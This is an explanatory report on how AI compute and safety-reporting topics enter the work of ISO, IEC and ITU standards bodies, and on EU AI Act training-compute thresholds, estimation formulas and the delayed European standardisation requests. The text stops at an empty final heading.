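# How AI compute and safety reporting enter the agendas of international standard-setting bodies

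## How a new topic gets onto a standards body's work programme

International standards are technical documents that experts from many countries agree on and anyone may use. They cover the dimensions of freight containers, the symbols on electrical equipment and, in recent years, parts of artificial intelligence (AI). Three organisations in Geneva produce the best-known standards: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

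Governments, companies and researchers now want AI developers to report training compute, energy use, incidents, safety test results and risk handling in a comparable way. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Comparable reports need shared definitions and counting methods. Standards bodies routinely produce these, but getting one to start work on a new topic is harder. ISO, IEC and ITU take up a topic only after someone entitled to propose it has done so and the members have agreed. The rules for this step determine who can propose a topic, how much support it needs and whether the resulting document can contain requirements.

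### The three bodies and their members

ISO works across nearly every field, and IEC covers electrical and electronic technology. Each admits one member per country, which ISO calls a Member Body and IEC calls a National Committee. Their joint rulebook uses "National Body" for both. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is the national body for the United States, and BSI is the national body for the United Kingdom. A national body need not be part of the government (ANSI is a private non-profit organisation), but it must take account of all the interests in its country and then cast a single vote.

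The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) is the joint rulebook of ISO and IEC. The current edition took effect on 5 October 2026. It replaces the previous edition and three separate supplements with one text (ISO, 2026). AI work fell under one of those supplements, which covered the two bodies' joint committee on information technology (ISO/IEC, 2024). Proposals from before October 2026 therefore followed somewhat different rules.

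That joint committee is ISO/IEC JTC 1. Each country has one vote, even if different organisations represent it in ISO and IEC. In 2017, JTC 1 set up a subcommittee for AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). ANSI runs the secretariats of both JTC 1 and SC 42, and must act in a purely international capacity in that role. SC 42 leaves the drafting to working groups: WG 1 for foundational standards, WG 2 for data, WG 3 for trustworthiness, WG 4 for use cases and applications, and WG 5 for computational approaches. It also runs joint working groups with committees in neighbouring fields such as software testing.

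Countries can join each committee as participating members (P-members) or observers (O-members). P-members must vote on every proposal and draft and contribute to meetings. O-members receive the documents and may comment. A P-member that misses a ballot gets a reminder, and if it gives no satisfactory answer within four weeks, it becomes an observer.

Only countries have a seat and a vote, but company employees can write much of a standard. National bodies appoint them to working groups as experts, where they act in a personal capacity rather than on behalf of their country.

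ITU, by contrast, is a specialised agency of the United Nations, and its Member States are governments. Companies and other organisations can join one of its sectors under their own names, as Sector Members. The relevant sector here is ITU-T, which writes standards for telecommunication and information technology and publishes them as "Recommendations".

### Why trade rules give standards weight

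Standards are not binding by themselves. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study that draws on 50 interviews with AI standards experts, Roberts and Ziosi explain why this matters more for safety standards than for interoperability standards. Industry adopts interoperability standards with little prompting because, for example, railway track of the wrong gauge is useless to everyone. A safety standard mostly protects people other than the company that pays to comply, so it typically needs a push from regulation, reputation or customers. Standards for reporting compute or incidents need the same kind of push.

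Legislators can prompt a standards body to take up a topic by referring to a standard in a law, and the European Union does something close to this when it requests standards in support of its AI Act. Trade law also gives regulators a reason to use international standards. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, aims to stop countries from using technical rules as hidden protectionism. Under Article 2.4, a country that writes a technical regulation must use the relevant international standard as a basis, if one exists, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective. Roberts and Ziosi describe this duty as an encouragement and the exceptions as broad, and they note that countries' standards diverge in practice. Their wording is a little weaker than the treaty's "shall", but it is probably right about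 how governments behave.

If ISO and IEC had a standard for counting training compute, a government that used the same method in a reporting rule would have a ready defence against trade complaints, while a government that devised its own method would have to justify it. However, the Agreement covers products, and it is unsettled how far a model that users reach only over the internet counts as one. The Agreement also cannot make a country regulate.

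Which standards count as international? Roberts and Ziosi call ISO, IEC and ITU the "Big Three" and describe them as formally recognised by the WTO. In the ISO/IEC account the test lies in how a standard came about. The WTO committee in charge of the Agreement has listed six principles:

- transparency
- openness
- impartiality and consensus
- effectiveness and relevance
- coherence
- the development dimension, meaning attention to the needs of developing countries

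The proposal forms and ballot periods exist partly to satisfy these principles. If a committee did not fully follow them, its standard would have a weaker claim to the special status that makes international standards attractive to regulators.

### Writing a proposal

The usual way in at ISO and IEC is the new work item proposal, abbreviated NP. If the topic lies within an existing committee's scope, ISO/IEC allow these parties to submit one:

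- a national body
- the secretariat of the committee
- another committee
- an outside organisation with category A liaison status
- the technical management board, which oversees all the technical work, or one of its advisory groups
- the Chief Executive Officer, whose title in both organisations is Secretary-General

A company or ministry that wants a new topic added must persuade someone on the list of eligible proposers to put it forward. If no existing committee covers the field, the proposer must ask for a new one, which is a bigger undertaking. All national bodies get 12 weeks to reply, two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least five of the supporters must intend to take an active part.

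A committee that is unsure about a subject can begin with a preliminary work item, a status for topics that are not yet mature enough for target dates. The committee can create one by an ordinary decision. Under the new rules, the item lapses if it has not led to a proposal within 24 months.

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Information technology -- Artificial Intelligence -- Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024) is a useful example of a completed proposal form because its subject is so close to safety reporting. Its reference number is ISO/IEC NP TS 25568, where TS stands for Technical Specification. The proposer is SC 42 itself, and the committee's contact is at ANSI. The proposed project leader, Qing An, has an Alibaba e-mail address. The form does not record who first had the idea. This is common, and Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on which organisations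 or individuals propose standards.

The purpose and justification section follows the title and scope, and in it the proposer has to argue for the new work. SC 42's justification describes the features of generative AI and then its risks. Easier access to knowledge might help malicious users without specialised training, for instance with chemical or biological weapons or with malware. Generated content might leak sensitive information, infringe copyright or cause errors in software that relies on it. SC 42 pairs five of the nine risks it lists with a benefit. For instance, the personal information that might leak also makes a customised assistant possible.

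Next the proposer has to show that nobody has done the work already. The form lists 16 existing or emerging documents and explains what each leaves open. ISO/IEC 23894, for example, gives general guidance on AI risk management but has no objectives or risk sources specific to generative systems. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, has controls for AI risk but none aimed at generative AI. In SC 42's reading, no existing standard settles which party should deal with which risk. Anyone proposing work on compute or incidents would have to show in this part of the form that it doesn't duplicate related work.

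The remaining fields are more administrative. Proposers state whether they attach a full draft or an outline, whether they know of relevant patents, and whether a similar proposal has gone to another standards organisation. They describe how the standard would affect large and small companies, government, consumers, labour, researchers and non-governmental organisations. They list relevant United Nations Sustainable Development Goals (SC 42 chose nine). They also suggest a working group (here WG 3, on trustworthiness) and a timetable (here 27 January 2025 to 20 January 2027).

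SC 42 filled in this form under the earlier rules. Since 5 October 2026, proposers have also had to show how the work fits the committee's strategic business plan, or explain why it cannot, and assess whether gender is relevant to the subject. Every project must now belong to a working group. A single maximum of 36 months has replaced the choice between 18-, 24- and 36-month schedules.

In the annex on justifications, ISO/IEC invite proposers to state whether the document is meant to set requirements an auditor can check, give guidance, or provide a text for regulators to cite. This suggestion deserves more attention from anyone with a regulatory aim, because proposers who leave the intended use of an AI reporting document vague put off their hardest argument until the drafting stage.

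### The ballot

The committee's chair and secretariat first check that the proposal is complete and within the committee's scope. They should finish this review within two weeks and may attach comments. The P-members then vote on the proposal by correspondence. The default voting period is 12 weeks. The chair can shorten it to eight after consulting the proposer, the committee's secretary and the central office, but ISO doesn't allow any length between the two. SC 42's ballot on generative AI risks ran from 29 October 2024 to 22 January 2025, which is 12 weeks and a day.

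To be accepted, a proposal needs the approval of two-thirds of the P-members voting, and a minimum number of the approving members must commit to the work by nominating experts. That minimum is four in a committee with up to 16 P-members and five in a larger one, such as SC 42. A committee may set a higher minimum, or ask the technical management board to accept a lower one if it can document that very few countries have the necessary knowledge.

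The counting rules can decide the outcome. Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without a written justification. Suppose 30 P-members respond, with 17 in favour, 8 against with reasons, 2 against without reasons and 3 abstaining. The proposal then has 17 of the 25 counted votes, or 68 per cent, and passes this test. If the two members who gave no reasons had each written a sentence of justification, it would have had 17 of 27, or 63 per cent, and failed. One sentence would be enough because the secretariat is not allowed to judge the quality of a justification.

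Of the two conditions, the demand for experts is the better test of support for a new subject like AI safety, because supplying an expert for up to three years takes much more commitment than voting yes. If a proposal wins the required two-thirds of the vote but lacks experts, the proposer has two weeks to request a further four-week ballot, in which members that voted yes can still name experts. If that meets the requirement, the proposal passes.

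An accepted proposal enters the committee's work programme as a numbered project. From that moment the topic is formally on the agenda.

### Stage codes and the later votes

ISO tracks every project with a four-digit stage code. The first two digits give the stage, and the last two give the position within it. Code 10.00 means that ISO has registered a proposal but not yet started the vote, and 10.20 means that the ballot is open. Nearly all the proposals in the list that ISO (2026) compiled for July are at 10.20. One of them, ISO/IEC NP 38502 on the governance of information technology, reached that stage on 31 July 2026 with a target date of 23 October, 12 weeks later.

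A proposer with a mature draft can ask to skip ahead. SC 42's form has boxes for registering the attached text as a working draft (20.00), a committee draft (30.00) or an enquiry draft (40.00). The full sequence for an International Standard under the current ISO/IEC rules is this:

| Code | Document | What moves it on |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | Preliminary work item (optional) | A proposal within 24 months |
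| 10 | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of P-members voting, plus experts from four or five of them |
| 20 | Working draft | Consensus in the working group |
| 30 | Committee draft | Consensus of the P-members, after 8 to 16 weeks for comments |
| 40 | Enquiry draft | 12-week vote: two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| 50 | Final draft | Six-week vote with the same thresholds |
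| 60 | Published standard | |

At stages 40 and 50, every national body may vote, including those that never joined the committee. A draft fails if more than one-quarter of the votes are negative, so a group of countries that took no part in the drafting can still block it. If the enquiry vote succeeds and the draft needs no technical changes, the project skips the final draft and goes straight to publication. The chair can also skip the committee draft if the experts already agree.

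At the middle stages, "consensus" requires not unanimity but that no important interested group maintain its opposition on a substantial issue. The committee's leadership decides whether such opposition exists and must try in good faith to resolve it. The objector has no veto and can only appeal.

Getting a topic onto the work programme does not guarantee that a standard will come out. A project faces automatic cancellation if it has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, or the enquiry stage six months before that. A project for an International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. Whether this pace suits AI is disputed.

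### Standard, specification or report

The choice of document type on the proposal form is among the most consequential for reporting, because it determines whether the document can contain requirements.

International Standards and Technical Specifications can both contain requirements, but a Technical Specification is meant for subjects still under development. An International Standard has to pass votes by all national bodies. A Technical Specification starts with the same proposal ballot, followed by a working draft and a single eight-week vote in which two-thirds of the committee's P-members voting must approve, with no enquiry among the wider membership. Competing specifications with different technical solutions may coexist, provided that none conflicts with an International Standard. SC 42 proposed its guidance on generative AI risks as a Technical Specification, which suited a field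 that had not settled. A committee can also turn a draft standard that fails a vote into a Technical Specification.

A Technical Report is easier to start than a standard but much weaker. The committee can start one by a simple majority without a proposal ballot, although it needs experts from as many countries as a standard would. Publishing it takes only a simple majority in an eight-week vote. The text must be purely informative, and ISO/IEC rule out requirements, recommendations and permissions. A Technical Report could survey how developers estimate training compute, but it could not recommend a method or specify what a developer should disclose. News that ISO "is working on" an AI safety topic therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these types of document the committee is preparing.

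### Bringing in a finished text: the PAS route

Some topics arrive with a document already written. A consortium, a group of companies or other organisations that writes specifications under its own rules, may want its published method to become an ISO/IEC standard. JTC 1 long had a procedure for this, called the Publicly Available Specification (PAS) route. JTC 1 first approved the consortium as a submitter. The consortium could then submit a finished specification, which skipped the drafting stages and went to the national bodies for a vote as a draft International Standard.

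On 5 October 2026 a single Adoption Process replaced both this route and a similar "fast-track" procedure. Through one channel, the committee's secretariat, any P-member or a category A liaison organisation can propose an existing published document, and the committee assesses whether it is relevant to its work programme and fills a specific gap. A second channel is for "Recognized Submitters" and appears to keep the idea of the approved outside organisation. ISO says the change will speed up publication where suitable content exists and avoid duplicate work.

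PAS is also the name of a document type, which may contain requirements but has a lower standing than an International Standard. A committee can publish a PAS to meet an urgent market need, either writing the text itself or adopting one from an outside organisation. For an outside text, the chair alone can start the eight-week ballot, which passes with a simple majority of the P-members voting. A PAS can remain in force for six years at most, and then lapses unless the committee has converted it into another type of document.

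Both paths suit a consortium better than the ordinary proposal does, because national bodies judge a finished text that the consortium wrote before any of them saw it.

### What liaison organisations can do

Liaison status is the other opening for organisations that are not national bodies. No liaison organisation ever votes, and beyond that its rights depend on one of three categories:

- **Category A** organisations take part in committee meetings, nominate experts to working groups and may propose new work items. Their experts can lead a project or chair a working group.
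- **Category B** is reserved for intergovernmental organisations that wish to stay informed. They see the documents, may comment and can observe meetings, but they cannot propose work.
- **Category C** organisations contribute to one working group. They take full part in its drafting but cannot lead it, and they cannot propose work either.

The committee must treat comments from category A and B organisations the same way as comments from countries. But an organisation that wants to put a new topic on the agenda needs category A status.

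To become a category A liaison with an ISO/IEC committee, an organisation must be a non-profit legal entity with members, which rules out a single AI company. Its membership must be open to applicants worldwide or across a broad region, and it needs relevant expertise and a process for reaching agreement among its stakeholders. Category C organisations need not be legal entities, but they too must be non-profit and multinational, with individuals, companies or countries as members, so a research institute without members does not qualify for either category. The central office consults the national body of the country where the applicant has its headquarters, which is ANSI for an American consortium applying to SC 42. If the national body objects, the case goes to the technical management board. Two-thirds of the committee's P-members that vote must then approve the application.

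### The ITU-T path

ITU-T takes up new work through written contributions to its study groups, not through a proposal ballot. Each study group covers a broad field and divides it into "Questions", which describe what the group studies over a four-year period. A Member State or Sector Member that wants new work sends a contribution ahead of a meeting and fills in a template with the title, the scope, the relation to existing standards and the members that support the idea. Delegates discuss the contribution, usually first in the small group that handles the relevant Question, and if the study group agrees, it adds the item to its work programme and appoints an editor.

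This process is quicker and less formal than those of ISO and IEC. A company that is a Sector Member can propose a topic in its own name, and a study group can accept it in a single meeting. Study groups decide by consensus rather than by a two-thirds vote, so a proposal with little support may pass if no one objects, while a determined opponent can delay a popular one.

Once a draft is ready, the study group sends it through one of two approval processes. Most technical texts follow the Alternative Approval Process, in which the study group gives its "consent" and ITU then publishes the draft for a four-week last call. If the draft receives only editorial comments, it becomes a Recommendation. A draft that receives substantive comments is revised and reviewed again, or goes back to the study group.

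The Traditional Approval Process is for texts with policy or regulatory implications. The study group "determines" that the draft is mature, and ITU then formally consults the Member States. Under the rules as revised in 2022, at least 70 per cent of the states that reply must support taking the decision at the study group's next meeting, and no one at that meeting may oppose approval. Sector Members have no part in the consultation. A method for metering a server's electricity use would normally take the other approval track, but a text about what governments should make AI developers disclose could well go through the Traditional Approval Process.

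### The entry routes compared

| Route | Who can start it | What it takes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New work item proposal (ISO, IEC) | National body, secretariat, another committee, category A liaison, management board, Secretary-General | Two-thirds of P-members voting; experts from four or five of them | International Standard or Technical Specification |
| Committee decision (ISO, IEC) | The committee | Simple majority; same number of countries with experts | Technical Report, or a PAS that the committee drafts |
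| Outside text as a PAS (ISO, IEC) | Committee chair | Simple majority in an eight-week ballot | PAS, for six years at most |
| Adoption Process, successor to the PAS route (ISO, IEC) | Secretariat, P-member, category A liaison, Recognized Submitter | A published document that fits the committee's work and fills a gap | International Standard |
| Written contribution (ITU-T) | Member State or Sector Member | Agreement at a study group meeting | ITU-T Recommendation, after one of two approval procedures |

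## Training compute in the EU AI Act and the request for European standards

At ISO, IEC and ITU, a new topic gets onto the agenda when a member or an admitted partner proposes it. The European Union can also start standards work through legislation. EU legislators pass a law with general requirements, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can then ask the European standards bodies to work out the technical detail. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, uses this method. Since August 2025, developers have had to estimate the training compute of their largest models and notify the Commission when it passes a threshold, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard on how to count it.

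### The threshold and the reporting duties

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can serve many tasks. The member states' governments and the European Parliament later added the rules for these models to the Commission's 2021 proposal, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026.

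Article 51 puts a general-purpose model in a stricter class, models "with systemic risk", if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes a model has them when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider, the Act's term for the company that puts a model on the market, can contest the classification. It has to show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

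The law firm WilmerHale explains in *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) that providers have two weeks to notify the Commission. The two weeks begin when the model meets the threshold or when the provider learns that it will, so the first estimate may be due before training has finished. Providers of models in this class must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure, and track and report serious incidents.

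The second reporting duty requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation with the contents listed in Annex XI of the Act. These include the compute used for training, for example as a number of floating-point operations, the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Energy and resource efficiency* that providers who do not know the energy consumption can base the figure on the computational resources they used. An error in the compute count can therefore carry over into the energy figure.

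Providers do not have to publish this documentation, but must show it on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they fall in the systemic-risk class, so developers of smaller open-source models need not record compute or energy use.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026, so for the first year providers were legally required to count training compute but faced no penalty for miscounting it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

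### Two ways to estimate training compute

The Act sets a threshold for training compute but does not specify how to measure it. Under guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued in July 2025, providers may use any method as long as the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent, and they must document their assumptions. The Commission describes two approaches, one based on the model's architecture and the other on the hardware.

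For many large language models, the architecture-based approach comes down to a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments it learns from). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

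Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The hardware-based approach needs no knowledge of the model's design:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak number of operations that one chip can perform per second, and U the share of that peak that the chips reach on average. Suppose a developer runs 16,000 chips for 60 days, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40 per cent utilisation. Sixty days are 5,184,000 seconds, so:

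16,000 × 5,184,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If both calculations described the same training run, they would differ by about 12 per cent, well inside the permitted margin. Both results are more than three times the threshold, so the difference would have no legal effect. Based on the hardware figures, a large developer using this cluster would pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold after about 18 days.

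The short formula for estimating training compute suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters at a time, so entering their full parameter count would overstate their compute. For these models, a provider has to count the operations in one full training pass and multiply by the number of passes.

Utilisation is the uncertain input in the hardware-based approach. A developer can measure it, but outsiders have to guess. The Commission also had to guess when it used published data to work out examples justifying its lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. One example is an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours. Assuming a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and 50 per cent utilisation, the Commission calculated about 10²³ FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation,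 the result would be 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, below the threshold.

The same examples show why the law counts operations rather than parameters. A language model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. Another model, with about six times as many parameters (3.8 billion), took only 7.5 × 10²² FLOP because it was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens.

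The 30 per cent margin is generous for a bright-line rule. A provider could use 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold, and still be within the margin if it reported 8 × 10²⁴.

### What counts as training

Disagreements about training compute come less from arithmetic than from which operations count as part of training a model. Two developers with perfect records can still report different totals if they count different operations.

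Under recital 111 of the Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, training compute includes the compute used for all activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment. Examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material written by another model or an earlier version of the same one. The European Commission considers a complete list of these activities impossible because methods change so quickly. Its general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

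Providers must count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including the compute for samples they discard. A developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to select the best. No provider has to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data.

If the developer of the 405-billion-parameter model used a model of the same size to generate 10 trillion tokens and kept one trillion for training, generation would take about 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at about two operations per parameter for each token. Under the Commission's rule, all of this compute counts. A developer who counted only the tokens kept for training would add a tenth as much. The difference hardly matters for a model already at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but 8.1 × 10²⁴ is 81% of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, so it could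 determine whether a smaller model crosses it.

The Commission leaves out several other kinds of compute:

- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), which do not improve the model
- exploratory research and failed experiments, if the only benefit was that people learned something
- the training of a "parent" model whose abilities a developer passes on to a smaller one, a technique called distillation
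- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during fine-tuning
- recomputation, where the chips repeat a calculation to avoid storing its result

The exclusion of parent models looks the most vulnerable. A developer could use well over 10²⁵ FLOP to train a large model, distil much of its ability into a smaller one, and count only the compute used for distillation towards the smaller model's total. The Commission could still designate the smaller model on other grounds, but the automatic trigger would not apply to it.

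Recomputation can inflate estimates made with the hardware-based approach. If the chips repeat the whole forward calculation for every token, they perform about eight operations per parameter instead of six, a third more. A utilisation figure measured on the chips would include this extra work, and the provider would have to subtract it.

### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

Developers have proposed their own rules for counting training compute. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by leading AI developers, sets out seven principles in its *Issue Brief* on the subject. The Forum would prefer thresholds based on capabilities, but accepts compute as a useful proxy until better measures exist. It argues that safety rules cannot apply consistently without clear measurement standards.

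Its principles overlap with the Commission's on several points and differ on others:

| Item | Commission guidelines | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Operations at low numerical precision | Count in full | Count in full |
| Recomputation | Does not count | Does not counts toward the total |
| Discarded branches of a model | Do not count if people only learned from them | Do not count |
| Non-public synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | No principle |
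| Several models merged into one | Training of all of them counts | Training of all of them counts if the developer then trains the result further |
| Tolerance | 30 per cent for the whole estimate | 5 per cent for simplifications |

The Commission's margin covers every source of error, including the uncertainty of a forecast made before training ends, while the Forum's 5 per cent tolerance is for steps that a developer knowingly leaves out of the calculation because they are small.

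Both sides exclude most of the work a developer tries and abandons. This keeps the count simpler, but the reported figure is far below the total compute a company uses to develop a model. Tracking a company's overall resources would require a different measure.

The Frontier Model Forum also proposes that a developer with several variants of one foundation model above a threshold should report only the best one in each fixed period, such as six months. It argues that assessing every variant would be very expensive and add little information. This is plausible for variants that differ only in tone or format, but less convincing for a variant with an unusual skill in one dangerous field, which might not be the "best" on general benchmarks. The Forum leaves additional reports on such variants to the developer's discretion. The Forum's members would have to do the reporting, and most of its choices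 reduce what they would have to count or report.

Researchers have also asked for common methods. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) on compute as a proxy for the capabilities of general-purpose models. The study covers hardware-based and parameter-based estimates, the difficulty of applying them to complex architectures, and the need for standardised methodologies. It appeared in the same year that the Commission allowed providers to choose their own method.

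### Article 40 and the request to CEN and CENELEC

Article 40 of the EU AI Act, *Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, requires the Commission to issue standardisation requests "without undue delay". These must cover all the requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and, "as applicable", the obligations for general-purpose models. Those obligations include technical documentation, so a request on general-purpose models could include a method for reporting compute.

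Article 40(2) of the EU AI Act says the request for standards must also cover reporting and documentation processes to improve the resource performance of AI systems. Its examples are the energy and other resources that a high-risk system consumes during its lifecycle, and the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. The clause does not mention training compute, but it would clearly be useful in a standard on documenting resources.

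Such a request goes to the European standards bodies. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart, are roughly the European equivalents of ISO and IEC. A third body, ETSI, covers telecommunications. Each body decides whether to accept a request. If it does, a committee drafts the standards, and the Commission then checks them against the law. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it get a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume that the companies meet the legal requirements the standard covers unless the authorities can prove otherwise. This presumption makes a harmonised standard much more valuable to a company than an ordinary one.

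The Commission sent its first request for AI standards in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC accepted it. SDIA, an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure, points out that the Commission sent the request many months before legislators finalised the Act. This timing easily explains why the request does not mention resource performance.

The second request is harder to explain. By June 2025 the Act had been in force for almost a year, and the Commission replaced the 2023 request with a new one to bring it into line with the final text. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten subjects:

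1. risk management
2. governance and quality of datasets
3. record keeping through logs
4. transparency and information for users
5. human oversight
6. accuracy
7. robustness
8. cybersecurity
9. quality management, including monitoring after a product is on the market
10. conformity assessment, which is the procedure for checking that a system complies

All ten concern high-risk systems. The request does not cover energy, compute or general-purpose models, and it mentions environmental protection only among the general policy objectives. The Commission stated in the decision that the scope and the list of deliverables should stay the same as in 2023. It updated the request to match the final Act but left out the subject that Article 40(2) had added.

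The words "as applicable" in Article 40 give the Commission some room to leave general-purpose models out of its request, but the sentence on resource performance has no such qualification. The Commission could reply that Article 40 provides for several requests and that a later one can cover energy. However, the Act also requires requests to be issued without undue delay, so that defence weakens with each year that passes.

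### Delays and the first harmonised standard

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to JTC 21, their joint committee on AI, set up in June 2021. The Danish standards body runs its secretariat, and experts join through their national standards bodies. European Commission officials attend as "European Counsellors". They do not draft the standards but can raise problems early, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards.

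JTC 21's work on the standards is behind schedule. The 2023 request set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. In the 2025 request, the European Commission moved the deadline to 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after the date of the decision, even though CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays in September 2024. After they missed the second deadline too, their technical boards agreed in October 2025 to exceptional measures, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They now aimed to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

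That announcement also effectively confirms that CEN and CENELEC accepted the 2025 request. The decision would have lapsed if they had refused the request, but the announcement treats it as an amendment to the work already under way.

One requested standard, EN 18286:2026, is complete so far. It describes a quality management system for companies that provide high-risk AI systems. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The other requested standards were still under development as of October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. The request expires on 28 February 2027.

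Legislators amended the AI Act in 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, citing the delay in standards as one reason. The duties for general-purpose models have had no standards either, but they took effect on schedule because the Commission had guidelines and a code of practice ready.

The process has also been criticised for its secrecy. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's office announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had raised the matter with the Commission (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

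### How European and international work connect

In many fields, it is normal for European standards bodies to adopt international standards. Under the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, European standards can refer to ISO standards or adopt them in full, and the Frankfurt Agreement has similar provisions for CENELEC and IEC. If SC 42 developed a method for counting compute, JTC 21 could therefore adopt it as a European standard without a second round of drafting.

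The European Commission's 2025 request for standards under the AI Act allows harmonised standards to build on ISO or IEC texts only if these are compatible with the Act's purpose, definitions and obligations, and with EU values. The Commission gives the example of ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, whose goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system in the Act. The Commission therefore asked for a new European text, which became EN 18286.

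In September 2024, the European Trade Union Confederation reported in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* that JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards for the AI Act jointly with ISO/IEC.

The same conditions would probably apply to compute. For example, the recital on cumulative compute includes synthetic data generation, so an international standard that left it out would be hard to use under the Act. An ISO/IEC committee that hopes for European adoption would do well to start from the Act's definition, even if some members would prefer a narrower one.

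### No request yet for general-purpose models

According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not issued a standardisation request for general-purpose models as of October 2026. Bundesnetzagentur, however, describes a single request covering both the resource consumption of high-risk systems and the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models, and says the standards are late. The text of the 2025 request does not support this account. The agency's description closely follows the wording of Article 40(2), so it probably describes what the Act requires rather than a request the Commission has sent.

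The Commission seems to be acting out of caution. MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is putting off standards for these models to test the existing code of practice first. The delay has some merit, because compute counting has changed with the spread of synthetic data and distillation, and a standard takes years to write and longer to correct. JTC 21 is also struggling with the ten subjects it already has. But each year without a common method adds another set of reports that nobody can compare with confidence.

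### The code of practice in the meantime

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice dates from 10 July 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. This voluntary code gives practical guidance on how providers can meet their obligations. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, in which providers can record a model's energy consumption.

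The European Commission calls codes of practice a temporary tool until harmonised standards exist. Signing still has advantages. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code, and it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Providers that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in another way, for instance by comparing their own measures with those in the code, and they may face more requests for information. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

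Signatories to the code do not get a presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard can provide. The code also adds nothing to the guidelines on how to count compute. Two signatories can fill in the same form using different counting methods, provided that each stays within the allowed margin.

If standards never arrive, the Commission can approve a code by a formal act that gives it general validity across the EU. It can also write "common specifications" itself if it has requested standards and they come too late or are not good enough. It cannot yet do this for general-purpose models, because it has not requested standards for them. When the AI Office assesses whether a provider complies, it may consider whether the provider has implemented relevant technical standards, which need not be harmonised ones. An ISO/IEC method for counting compute would therefore carry some weight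 in Europe from the day of publication, even without a request from the Commission.

### The closest projects

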